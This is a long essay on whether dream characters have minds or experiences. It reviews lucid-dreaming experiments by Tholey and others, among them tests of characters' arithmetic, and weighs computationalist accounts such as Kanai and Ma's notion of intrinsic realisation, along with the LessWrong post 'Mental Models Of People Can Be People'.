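In 1979, the psychologist Paul Tholey began experiments at Frankfurt University that went beyond asking dreamers for their impressions. He assumed that the dreamer's brain produces every figure in a dream, including the dream ego, and thought that one brain could, in theory, develop more than one consciousness. By consciousness he meant an "I" that takes part in events from its own position, through perception, memory, imagination and thought. So he looked for signs that dream characters see the scene from where they are, have their own access to memory, and can think creatively.

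*Consciousness and Abilities of Dream Characters Observed During Lucid Dreaming* (Tholey, 1989) reports a study of nine experienced lucid dreamers, all men, of whom seven were students and two were psychologists. Tholey instructed them to ask dream characters to draw or write something while facing the dreamer, name a word the dreamer did not know, find rhymes for a word, make up a verse, and do sums the dreamer had not worked out beforehand. The men wrote down or recorded each dream as soon as they woke, and the students did not discuss their reports with one another. Over several months Tholey collected 92 lucid dreams, at least six from each man.

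He required at least three of the nine dreamers to independently report a success before he accepted that characters could perform a task. By that standard, the characters could perform every task except arithmetic, which they did poorly.

The rule is a sensible guard against one dreamer's fanciful reports, but it doesn't show how well dream characters usually do. Tholey wanted to know whether any character could perform each task, so he gives no success rates for drawings or rhymes and says only that the number of correct solutions varied widely between dreamers. His examples, some of which are very good, are therefore closer to a collection of best performances than to a representative sample.

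### Where a character sees from

In one of the Frankfurt dreams, a man took the dreamer's pencil and sketched a face on a magazine. The face was upside down from the dreamer's side. In another, the dreamer's girlfriend stood opposite him and wrote "Lippestraße", the name of his street, which was also upside down to him. Tholey took such dreams to support the hypothesis that some characters draw and write as if they saw the scene from their own position.

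More than thirty years later, Dave Green, a visual artist and long-time lucid dreamer, tried the same thing by asking characters in his own dreams to draw for him. Zadra and Green (2025) describe the project in *To Dream, Perchance to Draw*. Over two years, Green sent the psychologist Antonio Zadra more than 40 dream reports, with copies of the drawings that he made from memory after waking. In one dream, Green and a tall blond man in dungarees lay on the pavement facing each other. The man drew a cat's head and a human head, both upside down to Green, then spun the sheet round so that they were the right way up.

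These dreams show that a sleeping brain can work out how a drawing would look from the far side, but this doesn't require a viewpoint for the character. Anyone who has watched a person write across a table has seen upside-down writing, and a brain that reconstructed the scene from the dreamer's side alone would also show the letters upside down. The details also suggest that the page in the dream was not very stable. When the Frankfurt dreamer turned the magazine through 180 degrees, the drawing stayed as it was, and he saw it the right way up only after some time. Green found new shapes and words on the sheet after the blond man had turned it.

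A character with its own viewpoint should also be ignorant of some things. Schmidt, Stumbrys and Erlacher (2014), in *Dream characters and the dream ego*, had 15 lucid dreamers hold up some fingers behind their backs and ask characters how many there were. Of 29 characters, 19 answered correctly. In a second experiment, seven lucid dreamers guessed numbers that characters had written down, and were right in 10 of 14 cases. The success rate expected by chance depends on which numbers people were likely to choose, but if every number from one to ten had been equally likely, guessing would have produced about three correct answers from the 29 characters.

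Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the dream ego and the characters are connected in some way. This is unsurprising, since one brain produces both, but the connection makes it harder to treat the characters as separate observers. Their answers reflected information that a person standing in front of the dreamer could not have seen. Two other possible explanations also don't involve a character who knows only what it has seen. The dreamers may have got right answers because they expected them, and in the second experiment the number may not have existed until the dreamer looked at it, after already guessing.

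Some dreamers report seeing from a character's viewpoint. Green once handed pen and paper to a middle-aged woman in a dream, then found himself at her desk, drawing as her. He heard his inner monologue in her voice, with a Yorkshire accent, saying "This is where I'm from." Tholey had developed a way to do this deliberately. In an example he quotes, a girl left her dream body, floated over to a young man and entered his body, where she saw how he perceived her and what he felt for her.

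Reports like these are the best evidence that a dreaming brain can give a character an inner life as well as a face and a voice. But they don't show that the inner life existed before the dreamer began to experience it. When a dreamer opens a door, the brain produces a room, and we don't assume that the room already existed in full detail. Similarly, the pink-haired woman's monologue may have begun when Green began to hear it. Whatever the shift implies about how many subjects there were, Green is the only person known to have heard the monologue.

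### Words the dreamer did not know

One of Tholey's dreamers asked a woman he knew for an unfamiliar word. "Orlog," she said at once, and added that it described their relationship. When he later asked her what it meant, she denied having said it, claimed the word had been "Charme", and gave him a warning glance. After waking, he found "Orlog" in a dictionary, as a Dutch word meaning roughly "quarrel". Another dreamer met an air stewardess called Cyra, who introduced herself as his dream companion. He said he had never heard the name, and a special dictionary gave its meaning as "she who belongs to the Lord".

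These characters may have used words that the dreamers had come across and forgotten, rather than words the dreamers had never known. A dreamer who says that he doesn't know a word can only mean that he doesn't recall it. People read and overhear many words that they couldn't produce on request, and Dutch is close enough to German that a student in Frankfurt could easily have come across "Orlog" and forgotten it. Tholey reports that characters sometimes gave dreamers correct information about their own past that they had forgotten, so a character's lines can evidently draw on memories that the dreamer can't recall.

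Coincidence may also have helped. A man who wakes with a strange word in mind and searches dictionaries has a fair chance of finding something like it in some language, and if he finds nothing, he has nothing to report. Dream characters do say strange words. Green's said "Veef" and "Drumpert". One of Tholey's, a small boy, fixed the rhyme in his own line of verse about postal transfers by changing "direkt" to "direktal", a word he had made up.

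The hardest case to explain away is from the dreamer who lived in Lippestraße. Before his girlfriend wrote the street's name in the dream, she slowly wrote "3ZWG", which meant nothing to him, even after he woke up. About two months later, he wrote it on a board and somebody told him it was the usual abbreviation for a three-room flat. In waking life, his girlfriend had wanted him to leave Lippestraße and move into a three-room flat with her. The character expressed an aim that the real girlfriend had, in a form the dreamer didn't understand, as the modelling premise would lead us to expect. But a brain preoccupied with an argument about flats would have had the street, the girlfriend and the abbreviation readily available, and could have combined them in one scene without working out what she believed or wanted.

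### Sums

Arithmetic is the only task on which researchers have counted dream characters' failures. In an early set of 32 lucid dreams from Tholey's nine participants, 60 characters attempted arithmetic problems, and none gave a correct answer above twenty. Some characters in later dreams correctly answered five times five or six times six, but each time the dream ego knew the answer first. Another character, Cyra, hesitated over eleven times eleven and answered 141 instead of 121.

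The mistakes often suited the characters who made them. A boy of six or seven answered "eighteen" to three times seven, and his teacher pushed forward to complain that the class had not got past ten yet. Another boy answered "eleven" to three times four. When the dreamer laughed at him, he gave a superior smile and explained that he had worked out seven plus four instead. Tholey saw some independence of mind in this. He may be right, but the excuse would sound the same if the brain had invented it after the mistake.

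In *Lucid dream mathematics*, Stumbrys, Erlacher and Schmidt (2011) tested only arithmetic, but in more detail. Twelve lucid dreamers, nine men and three women, took part at home in spring 2008. Those whose surnames began with A to L were to ask dream characters to add and subtract, and the rest were to ask for multiplication and division. The dreamers sent in 18 reports containing 47 usable problems.

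| Operation | Asked | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 10 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Subtraction | 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Division | 12 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Square root | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 13 | 5 | 20 | 9 |

Dream characters answered only 27.7% of the problems correctly at the first attempt. In four of the five partly correct cases, the character gave a wrong answer and then corrected it, and in the fifth it answered "8 or 9" to 5 + 4. Characters heard 3 + 4 five times and got it right once. They did better at multiplication and division, possibly because people learn their times tables by heart, so the brain can recall the answer without calculating it. But different dreamers did the two kinds of problem, so the difference may come from the dreamers or from chance.

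Some of the failures were strange. When asked for 18 − 6, one woman shook her head as if the question were very private and said she would never give the answer. Another replied "Gray zone" to 8 + 2. Two characters ran away, one in tears.

Stumbrys and colleagues also asked whether the dreamers had known the answers. When a dreamer knew the answer by heart, characters gave 8 right answers and 10 wrong ones. When the dreamer didn't know it, they gave 2 right and 7 wrong. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two right answers were to 66 ÷ 6 and 15 ÷ 3, which is weak evidence against the idea that a character can do only sums the dream ego has already done. In another dream, a man was thinking that 15 ÷ 3 was 3 when his brother, a character in the dream, correctly said 5. But both problems are easy for an awake adult, so the dreamers' brains already held the answers.

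LaBerge, a pioneer of laboratory research on lucid dreams, thought the characters' poor arithmetic was evidence against their being conscious. He made this case to Tholey in London in 1989, in a discussion that Holzinger (1990) edited as *Conversation Between Stephen LaBerge and Paul Tholey in July of 1989*. He argued that the answer to five times five just appears, as rhymes do, but that to multiply 12 by 17 you have to hold one result in mind while you work out another. LaBerge, following the psychologist Bernard Baars, pictured consciousness as a global workspace in which we can keep such results available. The characters' trouble with arithmetic suggested to him that they had no such workspace.

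Tholey replied that some characters had recited poems of up to ten lines, which they must have stored somewhere, and LaBerge answered that "Kubla Khan" had simply come to Coleridge. Tholey also pointed out that a child who can't do sums is conscious, whereas a machine that can do them isn't. The child is a good counterexample to the idea that bad arithmetic proves the absence of experience. So is the dreamer in the later study who took 8 to be 10 throughout his dream and made 8 + 2 equal 12, since he was muddled but still having experiences. LaBerge's explanation also doesn't fit all the failures, because characters usually got 3 + 4 wrong even though it requires no carrying.

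Comparing characters with dreamers is more relevant to the modelling premise. The sleepers whom Konkoly and colleagues questioned in the laboratory gave far more right answers than wrong ones, while the characters in the arithmetic study gave more wrong answers than right ones. The comparison is very rough, since the questions and the people were different and the laboratory participants had practised. But if a brain produced a character by using the dreamer's own ability to think, we would expect the character to be about as good at 3 + 4 as the dreamer is. The results look more as if the brain predicts that the answer should be a number and supplies one without calculating it.

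Another study that Stumbrys and colleagues mention fits this pattern. Stumbrys and Daniels (2010) asked nine lucid dreamers to find a wise-looking character, such as a guru, and give it a problem. The characters' metaphors seemed better than the participants' own, but the characters struggled with logic puzzles. There are many good metaphors, and one can come all at once, whereas a logic puzzle usually has one solution that takes several steps in the right order to reach.

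### Surprise and expectation

Green asked characters in his lucid dreams for drawings, and they constantly surprised him, although he knew that his own brain was producing them. A man at a bus stop asked how many times they had to do this. Two girls in a playground giggled and told Green that he had asked them the same thing last time. A woman said "No, I can't do that," and flew away. An older man called Benji was in too much of a rush to draw, but he became fascinated once Green explained the project, and set to work. Green's girlfriend kept writing the name "Sally", and when he asked her why, she burst into tears. Zadra and Green observe that even a lucid dreamer rarely knows what a character will say or do next.

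When a dream character's remark surprises the dreamer, this shows only that the dreamer cannot observe the process that produced it, not that somebody else thought of it. Much of what our brains do is hidden from us in the same way. A name comes back an hour after we have stopped trying to remember it, and we don't credit it to another person. During his talk with Tholey, LaBerge made up a rhyme for Goethe's last words on the spot, and he had no more idea than anyone else how he had done it.

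In one of Green's dreams, he gave a sheet of paper to a young woman with an umbrella and saw that the paper already had a patterned hexagon and some moon shapes on it. As far as he knew, no one had drawn them. The hexagon was as unexpected as anything the woman went on to do, but nobody would infer from that that the paper had a mind.

Zadra and Green suggest some reasons why the brain might hide from the dreamer what will happen next. Several theories treat dreams as practice for threats or social life, or as a way for the brain to try out imagined situations and register how the dreamer reacts. None of this would work well if the dreamer knew what was coming. These reasons would apply equally whether the brain modelled a character's mind or only produced the character's words, so the dreamer's surprise doesn't favour either account.

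LaBerge told Tholey that how characters act depends largely on what the dreamer expects. "That's wrong!" Tholey replied. His doctoral students had expected characters to be incompetent and were astonished at what they could do. This is a fair objection to the claim that expectations determine everything characters do, but LaBerge had said "largely" and had distinguished how characters act from what they can do. People can also have expectations they don't notice. Green had asked dozens of characters for drawings, which could explain why he dreamed of one who was sick of being asked. Tholey found that characters whom a dreamer had fixed with a stare in one dream might turn up in a later dream wearing a hood, which the dreamer's memory of the first dream is enough to explain.

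Even the drawings are hard to interpret. Most were in something close to Green's own style, and Zadra and Green say that what the characters drew was more original than how they drew it. This might mean that all the characters drew with Green's skills. But Green redrew the pictures from memory after waking, which would have made them look more like his own work whoever had drawn them.

The evidence also comes from very few people. Tholey's 1989 paper, the arithmetic study, the two guessing experiments and Green's dreams involved at most 44 lucid dreamers, and fewer if anyone answered more than one appeal on the German website that recruited for the arithmetic and guessing experiments. Most of the evidence is what they wrote down after waking, without a recording to confirm that they had been dreaming lucidly. Zadra and Green chose 15 of the reports to print because those best captured what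 interested them. In the arithmetic study, the dreamers asked the two set problems as instructed in only 10 of the 18 reports.

These doubts still allow a modest version of the modelling premise. Dreaming brains very often represent what characters feel about the dreamer, and sometimes they have a character pursue an aim, hold a grudge or change its mind in a way that makes sense. It is reasonable to think that some modelling of minds contributes to this. But the experiments give no good reason to think that the modelling is continuous, separates what a character knows from what the dreamer knows, or includes much reasoning.

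The researchers make no strong claims about experience either. Tholey wrote that his findings seemed to support rather than disprove the hypothesis that characters are conscious, but that nobody could ever prove it beyond doubt. He recommended treating characters as if they were conscious because dreamers who talked things over with a hostile character, instead of fighting it, often made peace with it. He thought this could end nightmares. Zadra and Green say that characters may have no consciousness of their own, and describe them as acting like "autonomous organizations of information within the dreaming brain".

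### Could a character signal to the laboratory?

Tholey wanted evidence that did not depend on the dreamer's account. A lucid dreamer's real eyes move with the dreamed ones, so Tholey proposed testing whether another dream character could also signal through the sleeper's eyes. He thought this possible because in cases of what was then called multiple personality, different personalities seemed able to take over a patient's speech and movements. He also suggested a test that needs no signal, based on LaBerge's report that a sleeper's brain waves change when the dream ego begins a new activity, much as they do in waking life. A researcher could look for similar changes when another character starts to sing or count while the dream ego continues what it was doing.

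LaBerge agreed that such experiments were necessary but doubted that a character could signal. He guessed that only one system at a time can access the motor output. If he was right, a character could move the eyes only by displacing the dream ego. That would be very hard to distinguish from what happened to Green at the pink-haired woman's desk, where the dreamer took up a new position and went on acting from there.

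Eye signals are also hard to attribute to a dream character. A dreamer who watches a character look left and right is likely to follow with his own gaze, and the electrodes would then record a clear signal made by the dream ego. The dream ego could try to avoid this by staring at a fixed point, but Tholey found that a fixed stare tends to wake the dreamer.

It isn't clear whether anyone has carried out the test. In 1989 Tholey wrote that his group had begun experiments of this general kind and was still improving the apparatus. That July, he and LaBerge discussed the signalling test as something yet to be done. Neither Tholey's paper nor the conversation gives a result, and Zadra and Green don't mention one when they review earlier experiments on dream characters. Someone may have tried it without publishing.

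A clear signal would show that the process behind a character can move the sleeper's muscles while the dream ego is busy with something else, but not that the character experienced anything. As LaBerge said in Holzinger's transcript, automatic systems can produce movements too. Tholey accepted that no recording would prove a character conscious, and said he had never claimed that characters were. He added that nobody can prove that another waking person is conscious either. LaBerge answered that he and Tholey each had a brain, whereas the only brain in a dream is the dreamer's. Tholey replied that the dream ego doesn't have a brain of its own either, and LaBerge allowed that there could be more than one dream ego.

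Tholey suggested that people sometimes fail to remember a dream because the conscious figure in it was not the dream ego. This seems hard to check by asking the person who wakes up.

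## Representing a person and implementing one

Even if Johnson's brain modelled his opponent's beliefs and aims, it doesn't follow that the opponent had any. That conclusion also requires the implementation premise, and the best-known objection to that premise is Searle's. Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness*, quotes Searle's observation that nobody expects a computational model of London's rainstorms to make people wet. Searle thinks it is the same mistake to expect a computational model of consciousness to be conscious.

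He is right about the storm. Wetness requires water, and a computer running a weather model contains changing voltages instead. But some things are preserved in simulation. Reichert borrows an example from his colleague Shamil Chandaria, in which a computer simulates the hardware of a pocket calculator. The simulated calculator has no plastic case or wires, but it still calculates, since anyone who enters 7 + 5 gets 12 and can use the answer.

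So the objection depends on whether experience is more like wetness or more like calculating, and the storm comparison doesn't show which. Searle assumes that experience is like wetness, while someone who infers that a simulated brain is conscious simply because it simulates a conscious one assumes that experience is like calculating. A strict computationalist already holds the second view, so the storm comparison gives them no reason to dismiss dream characters.

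A simulated calculator really adds numbers, but a dream could be more like a film of a calculator, which only shows the addition. The calculator example therefore doesn't establish that a dreaming brain implements a dream character rather than just representing one.

Another of Reichert's examples helps separate representing from computing. The same equation describes a weight bobbing on a spring and a pendulum making small swings. When a computer solves it, one of its numbers can stand for the stretch of the spring or the angle of the pendulum, and nothing in the machine determines which. So what the computer represents depends partly on its user. Similarly, a man may take a dream character to be his boss, then decide after waking that it was his father. This might change whom the character represented, but it can't change what his brain was computing during the dream.

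### Three relations between a model and a mind

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma define the relevant relations more exactly:

- One system externally simulates another when an observer interprets its states as representing the other's states. A weather model does this for a storm.
- A system implements a computation in the sense already given for the turnstile, except that its states must go through the right steps under the disturbances the computation covers as well as for other inputs.
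- A system intrinsically realises a computation when it implements it and the states are its own. Each state must be a real division in the system, one that affects how it behaves and how it responds to being disturbed, rather than a grouping that an observer has chosen.

Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness is computational, it depends on intrinsic realisation. They don't require duplication, which would also mean copying the original's physical make-up.

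This makes the implementation premise more demanding. For it to be true, some state in Johnson's brain must have been the opponent's belief that he was winning, and that state must have functioned as a belief. Being able to describe the dream as containing a man who believed he was winning is not enough.

### When two states are the same

In earlier work, Kanai and Ma proposed a way of identifying a system's states without relying on anybody's labels. Two states are the same if the system would give the same outputs from either of them, whatever inputs came next. Suppose a turnstile controller keeps a trace of whether the last coin was silver or copper, but the trace never affects when the bar opens or locks. Physically the controller has two open states. By this rule it has one. If $b_x(w)$ is the output of a system that starts in state $x$ and receives the sequence of inputs $w$, then

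$$x \sim y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad b_x(w) = b_y(w) \ \text{ for every } w.$$

Once someone has specified what counts as an input and an output, the system's behaviour determines its states. But the rule ignores how the system produces its outputs. A table listing the right output for every possible history of inputs would have the same states as the system it copied. Kanai and Ma now think the rule is too weak for consciousness, since on many theories consciousness depends on what happens inside the system, for example whether signals loop back or whether one part makes information available to the rest.

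They illustrate the problem with a system that has two switches, $x$ and $y$, each set to 0 or 1. Only $x$ is visible from outside. At each step, $x$ takes the value that $y$ had. Meanwhile $y$ becomes 1 if exactly one of $x$ and the input $u$ was 1, and otherwise becomes 0:

$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus u_t.$$

If $x$ starts at 0 and $y$ at 1, and the input stays at 0, the visible switch reads 0, 1, 0, 1. If we run it again but force $y$ to 1 at the second reading, the visible switch reads 0, 1, 1, 1, because the change to $y$ carries into every later state.

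A table of outputs would also print 0, 1, 0, 1, but no component in it plays the role of $y$, so there is no component whose value we could force. A recording of a single run is even more limited, like the film of the turnstile. Kanai and Ma also consider a long chain that computes each step in a different component. It matches the original's outputs until the chain runs out, but no single component plays the role of $y$ throughout. They leave open whether that difference matters for consciousness.

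The revised rule also covers disturbances of the system's inner parts. Two states are the same only if the system would respond the same way in both to every such disturbance and every input, whichever parts one then measures. The disturbances and measurements must fit the system's physical organization, so an observer cannot invent parts to measure.

With this in place they prove a conditional result. Let $K(P)$ be the organization that the revised rule finds in a system $P$, and suppose that some feature of experience, $Q$, depends on nothing else. If a system $M$ realises the same organization as a conscious system $B$, then

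$$K(M) \cong K(B) \quad \text{implies} \quad Q(M) = Q(B).$$

Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. Its value is in showing that anyone who denies experience to $M$ must either deny that experience depends on this sort of organization or say which piece of the organization $M$ lacks.

The result implies that if Johnson's opponent had implemented the organization of a conscious person, he would have had that person's experiences. It doesn't rule out experiences if he didn't match any human being, because he might still have matched some simpler subject.

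### A lasting opponent or an improvised one

Johnson's brain could have produced the contest of wit in very different ways. It may have run the opponent as a lasting process, with states that encoded the opponent's beliefs, memory of the argument and goals. Johnson's remarks would have changed those states, which would have shaped the replies and persisted while Johnson was looking at something else.

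Or perhaps his brain improvised the opponent. It kept track of the scene, including the formidable talker in it, and whenever a reply was due, it produced something such a man might say. The words came from Johnson's own wit, his memory of the conversation and his fear of losing. Between replies, the opponent consisted only of a figure and a label.

Both brains could have produced the same dream, word for word. An improvising brain could have kept the opponent consistent by checking its record of what he had already said.

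A commenter on *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* illustrates the difference with two extreme cases. One is a computer emulation of the commenter's nervous system, good enough to write about its experiences for the same reasons the commenter does. The other is a Markov model, a program that chooses each next word from statistics about the few words before it, trained on the commenter's old writing. It might print a passable sentence about what it is like to see red, but the experience behind that sentence was the commenter's, from years before. The commenter suspects that most mental models of people are closer to the Markov model. The post's author disagrees, having had long and coherent conversations with characters. Those conversations are weak evidence for a lasting character, because the author's own memory and intelligence could have kept them coherent.

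A dreaming brain could implement a character even if it produces his words one line at a time, because a computation can run in bursts as long as each burst starts from the state in which the last one ended. The brain implements a dream opponent if it carries his beliefs and aims forward from one line to the next, but not if it carries forward only a transcript and the label "clever and hostile". Some cases will fall in between, such as a brain that preserves a character's grudge but forgets the reason for it.

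Intervening inside these brains would help to tell them apart. Suppose an experimenter could alter Johnson's sleeping brain to make the opponent believe that Johnson had cheated his brother. If the opponent is a lasting process, the change should affect his tone, his choice of subject and whether he accepts a glass of wine, while Johnson's own beliefs stay the same. If the brain is improvising, there is no such belief to change. The experimenter would have to alter the replies one by one, or alter the brain's record of the scene, which would probably affect Johnson too.

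An experimenter could learn just as much by disrupting the dream. They could try to erase the opponent's memory of how the argument began and see whether Johnson still remembered it. Or they could hold Johnson's attention elsewhere for a minute and check whether anything belonging to the opponent kept developing.

Another commenter on the post would expect a second mind to sometimes mishear, get distracted by its own thoughts, or resist being talked to. The commenter's imagined characters do none of this, and after a break they resume exactly where they stopped. Dream characters fit these expectations somewhat better, since several of them refused to draw for Green and one flew away, although a refusal is easy to improvise.

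The decisive interventions seem impossible at present, because nobody knows which brain states would carry a character's beliefs. A lucid dreamer can change only what a character hears and observe only what it says and does. Tholey's characters got sums wrong, which fits an improvising brain, but a lasting character who was bad at arithmetic would also have got them wrong.

Kanai and Ma add the restriction that the parts of a system that would produce its other possible responses must also be active in producing its actual one. They introduce this to deal with idle parts, which caused the problem with the clamp and the toothache. The restriction is quite severe for dream characters. If Johnson had asked his opponent about his childhood, Johnson's brain would no doubt have invented one, but that ability doesn't give the opponent childhood memories before he is asked. The restriction may be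 too severe, since a waking person's childhood memories are also idle most of the time. It needs some way to distinguish a memory that nobody is using from one that doesn't exist yet.

### Where a character ends

To ask whether a character realises the right computation, we first need to know which part of the brain's activity is the character.

We could count only what is specific to the opponent as part of him: his face, his voice, his attitude to Johnson and a few facts about him. That is probably too little to make up a mind. If we also include the systems that found his words, recalled his facts and gave his remarks their emotional force, that may be plenty for a mind, but those systems were also Johnson's. The post's definition of a mental model of a person fits this broader view. It defines the model as the collection of processes and information in a brain that generates a character's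 behaviour, which could include much of what the author thinks with when the character is talking.

Borrowing in this way could help a character qualify. One commenter thinks that a modelled person may be close in moral significance to the author, because both run on the same hardware. Another draws a less alarming conclusion, arguing that if people simulate other minds on their own hardware, simulating someone's pain in enough detail should be extremely uncomfortable for the person doing it, but imagining a character in agony usually isn't.

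The post's author replies that their characters can have an analogue of pain that affects their behaviour much as real pain would, without the author feeling any. This may be true, but it makes it less clear what the analogue is. If the author's pain system isn't producing it, the obvious alternative is the author's knowledge of how people in pain behave. The post's case of someone who simulates a whole human in their head, molecule by molecule, shows at most that a brain could contain pain its owner doesn't feel, and nobody writing a novel does anything like that.

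Interventions could also help locate the boundary between the dreamer and a dream character. Two processes are separate to the extent that someone can change one without changing the other. Dream characters do badly by this standard when they know how many fingers the dreamer is holding up out of sight. But waking people also share information, sometimes by accident, so one such case doesn't show that there is only one process.

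Kanai and Ma concede that their account doesn't yet settle such questions. A system can have real divisions at several scales, from single cells to large networks, and they have no rule for choosing the scale that matters for consciousness. Their result applies once someone has specified the two systems and the scale. Specifying them is easier for a brain simulated on a computer, because the programmer can say which variables belong to the simulated brain and which belong to the operating system. The dream opponent has no programmer who could say which variables belong to him.

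### Characters as contents of the dreamer's world

Much dream research hardly considers this boundary. In *The Avatars in the Machine*, Revonsuo, Tuominen and Valli describe a dream as a simulation of the waking world, with a virtual self at the centre of a virtual place whose objects include people. They call these people avatars, a term from virtual reality for a simulated figure that plays the part of a real human being. On this view, Johnson's opponent was part of what Johnson experienced, just as the room was.

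Some of the figures Revonsuo and colleagues collect suggest that brains are better at producing a person's appearance than a person's mind. About 90% of dream characters look exactly like their waking counterparts. Yet in two studies, more than half of the characters were odd in some way, usually in what they said or did. The dreamer's own figure was rarely distorted. This is roughly what we would expect if the brain were improvising. But they also mention another possibility, that odd behaviour is useful because it makes the dreamer work harder to understand other people. Nor does odd behaviour show that a character has no experiences, since a subject of experience can behave oddly too.

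Revonsuo and colleagues also report a study by McNamara and colleagues, who counted how often people's reports of dreams and waking life described working out what somebody else was thinking or feeling. This happened in 39 of 100 reports from REM sleep, 29 of 100 from other sleep and 12 of 100 from waking life. Revonsuo and colleagues take this as support for their theory that dreams give the dreamer practice in reading minds. They don't discuss whether dream characters have minds, and the dreamer could practice on characters without them, just as a pilot can train in a flight simulator.

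They come closest to the question in their conclusion, where they write that avatars consist of "subjectively-experienced phenomenal features", such as colours and shapes as they appear to someone, evidently the dreamer. If a character consists only of these features, nothing in it could have experiences of its own.

But this describes the character as he appears to the dreamer, and the same description fits people in waking life. Revonsuo and colleagues hold that waking experience is also a simulation produced by the brain, but constrained by the senses. When Johnson argued with a friend over dinner, the friend as Johnson saw and heard him was a content of Johnson's world-simulation. The friend still had his own mind, in his own head. So there can be a subject behind a content of somebody's experience. In a dream, that subject would have to be somewhere in the dreamer's brain, and the theory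 doesn't settle whether one could be.

Revonsuo and colleagues treat the dreamer's own figure, the dream ego, as an avatar too, and *The Simulation Theories of Dreaming* (Revonsuo, Tuominen and Valli, 2015) describes the dream world as home to "a simulated self". If no simulated figure could have experiences, the dream ego couldn't either. The natural answer is that the experiences belong to the dreamer, whose brain produces both the dream ego and the other character, and who experiences the scene from the dream ego's position. That explains why Johnson felt his own mortification and not his opponent's triumph, but it doesn't rule out that somebody else felt the triumph.

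A strict computationalist can't simply adopt the simulation theory of Revonsuo and his colleagues as an answer. They base it on a form of materialism in which consciousness is a higher level of organization in the brain, and Revonsuo calls his position "biological realism" on his University of Skövde page. By "simulation" they mean an experienced world that resembles the waking one. They don't claim that whatever implements the right computation has experiences, so, unlike a strict computationalist, they don't need to explain why a dream character fails to implement it.

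### What a modelled person lacks

*Mental Models Of People Can Be People* makes the opposing case, arguing that whatever a modelled person lacks, some other conscious being could lack too.

The author's cases are stronger than they may seem, since few people would deny experience to any of the beings in the middle column below. The last column lists what the post leaves out.

| What the model may lack | A being that also lacks it | What that being still has |
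|---|---|---|
| Detailed senses | A human who gets abstract information through a neural interface | A whole human brain |
| Continuous time | A simulated human whose computer skips ahead or rewinds | Full detail at every moment the computer does work through |
| Human-like behaviour | A conscious alien | A working mind of some other kind |
| Separateness from its host | A human whom a conscious AI simulates within its own main process | All the detail of a human |

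For emotions and beliefs, the author can think of only small differences and would like to hear of a better one.

A subject might survive each of these losses separately but not all of them together, so what conscious beings have in common could be complicated. Perhaps each has at least some of the features on a certain list. The author might fairly answer that such a list looks contrived, and that anyone could draw one up to exclude whatever they wanted.

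The last column suggests something less contrived, which is that a rich process with its own states survives the loss in each case. The human with the neural interface still has memories, worries and moods that influence one another, and the skipping computer still computes a complete human being between skips. It is disputed whether a character has such a process, so these cases can't show that a subject could exist without one.

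However, the loss of many capacities at once does not necessarily mean that there is no subject. Dreamers have experiences even though they are largely cut off from the senses, forget where they live, reason badly and move from a kitchen to a railway station without a journey. If a critic listed the features a subject needs without considering sleep, the list might exclude even Johnson while he was dreaming.

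For a computationalist who dismisses modelled people, the best available answer is that they lack a lasting process of their own. This is a claim about brains and could turn out to be false of some characters. The post also makes a reasonable point about evidence, that one should judge a model by its best moments, because a writer who can't get a character to speak on Tuesday may manage it on Wednesday. Average results from dream characters therefore don't settle what the most vivid ones are like. (The author has stopped creating detailed models of people while awake, at some cost to understanding others, but can't be sure what happens during sleep.)

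### Dream characters and full brain simulations

Many computationalists want to say that Johnson's opponent felt nothing but that a complete simulation of Johnson's brain would feel what Johnson felt. These claims are consistent if they deny the opponent feelings because he lacked detail. A complete simulation has, by stipulation, everything in Johnson's brain that matters to the computation, while the opponent probably had very little of it. Other reasons for denying that he had feelings apply to the simulation differently.

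| Reason for denying experience | Johnson's opponent | A complete brain simulation on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too crude | Probably applies | Doesn't apply |
| It has no lasting states of its own | May apply | Doesn't apply |
| It is only a simulation | Applies | Applies |
| It has no physical body | Applies | Applies, unless it controls a robot |
| It runs inside another subject | Applies | Applies only if the computer is conscious |
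| It isn't living tissue | Doesn't apply | Applies |

A computationalist who thinks a simulated brain would be conscious can still deny that the dream opponent was, because he was modeled too crudely or lacked lasting states, but not because he was only a simulation. Whether they can also cite his being inside another subject depends on the nesting premise. Biological naturalists' requirement of living tissue counts only against the computer, since the dreamer's brain is living tissue.

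We still have to be careful with "lack of detail", because every real simulation leaves something out. A computer rounds its numbers, and a programmer may ignore the exact position of each molecule. Kanai and Ma handle this by assuming that small differences in organization make only small differences to experience. If two systems' organizations differ by less than $\varepsilon$, and each unit of difference can change experience by at most $L$, then their experiences differ by less than $L\varepsilon$.

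If we measure differences in experience on a scale where 1 is the whole difference between Johnson's experience and none at all, and $L$ is 2, then a simulation that differs from his brain by 0.01 has experiences within 0.02 of his. If the opponent differed from any conscious person by 5, the formula would put the difference in experience below 10, which is uninformative on a scale that ends at 1. So the formula implies that an accurate simulation has experiences much like Johnson's, but not that a crude one has none. Even the conclusion about the accurate simulation depends on the supposition, because if experience switches on at some threshold, a rounding error near it could matter a great deal.

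A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that a "faithful" simulation of a person can mean one that closely resembles an original or one that is detailed in itself. Only the simulated person's own detail seems relevant to whether there is a subject. A character in a dream of one's mother can be very unlike her, but that doesn't count against the character's having experiences, just as your being unlike my mother doesn't count against your having them. A perfect likeness of the mother's face and voice wouldn't count in favour either.

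This means that the dream opponent's simplicity alone doesn't show that he had no experiences, because most subjects of experience have simpler minds than Samuel Johnson's. If mice have experiences, a computationalist who dismisses the opponent for lack of detail has to say what a mouse's brain does that Johnson's brain didn't do in generating the opponent.

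## What computational theories require of a conscious subject

Scientific theories of consciousness are the obvious place to look for something a mouse's brain does that Johnson's brain didn't do when it generated his opponent. Each theory proposes a mechanism that distinguishes brain states that somebody experiences from those that nobody does. For a strict computationalist, each mechanism is a candidate for "the right computation".

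In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Science of Consciousness* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues took as a working hypothesis that computations of the right kind are necessary and sufficient for consciousness. To assess AI systems, they drew 14 "indicator properties" from five groups of theories and from work on agency and embodiment. These include feedback within perception and a model of one's own attention. The more indicators a system has, the better a candidate it is for consciousness.

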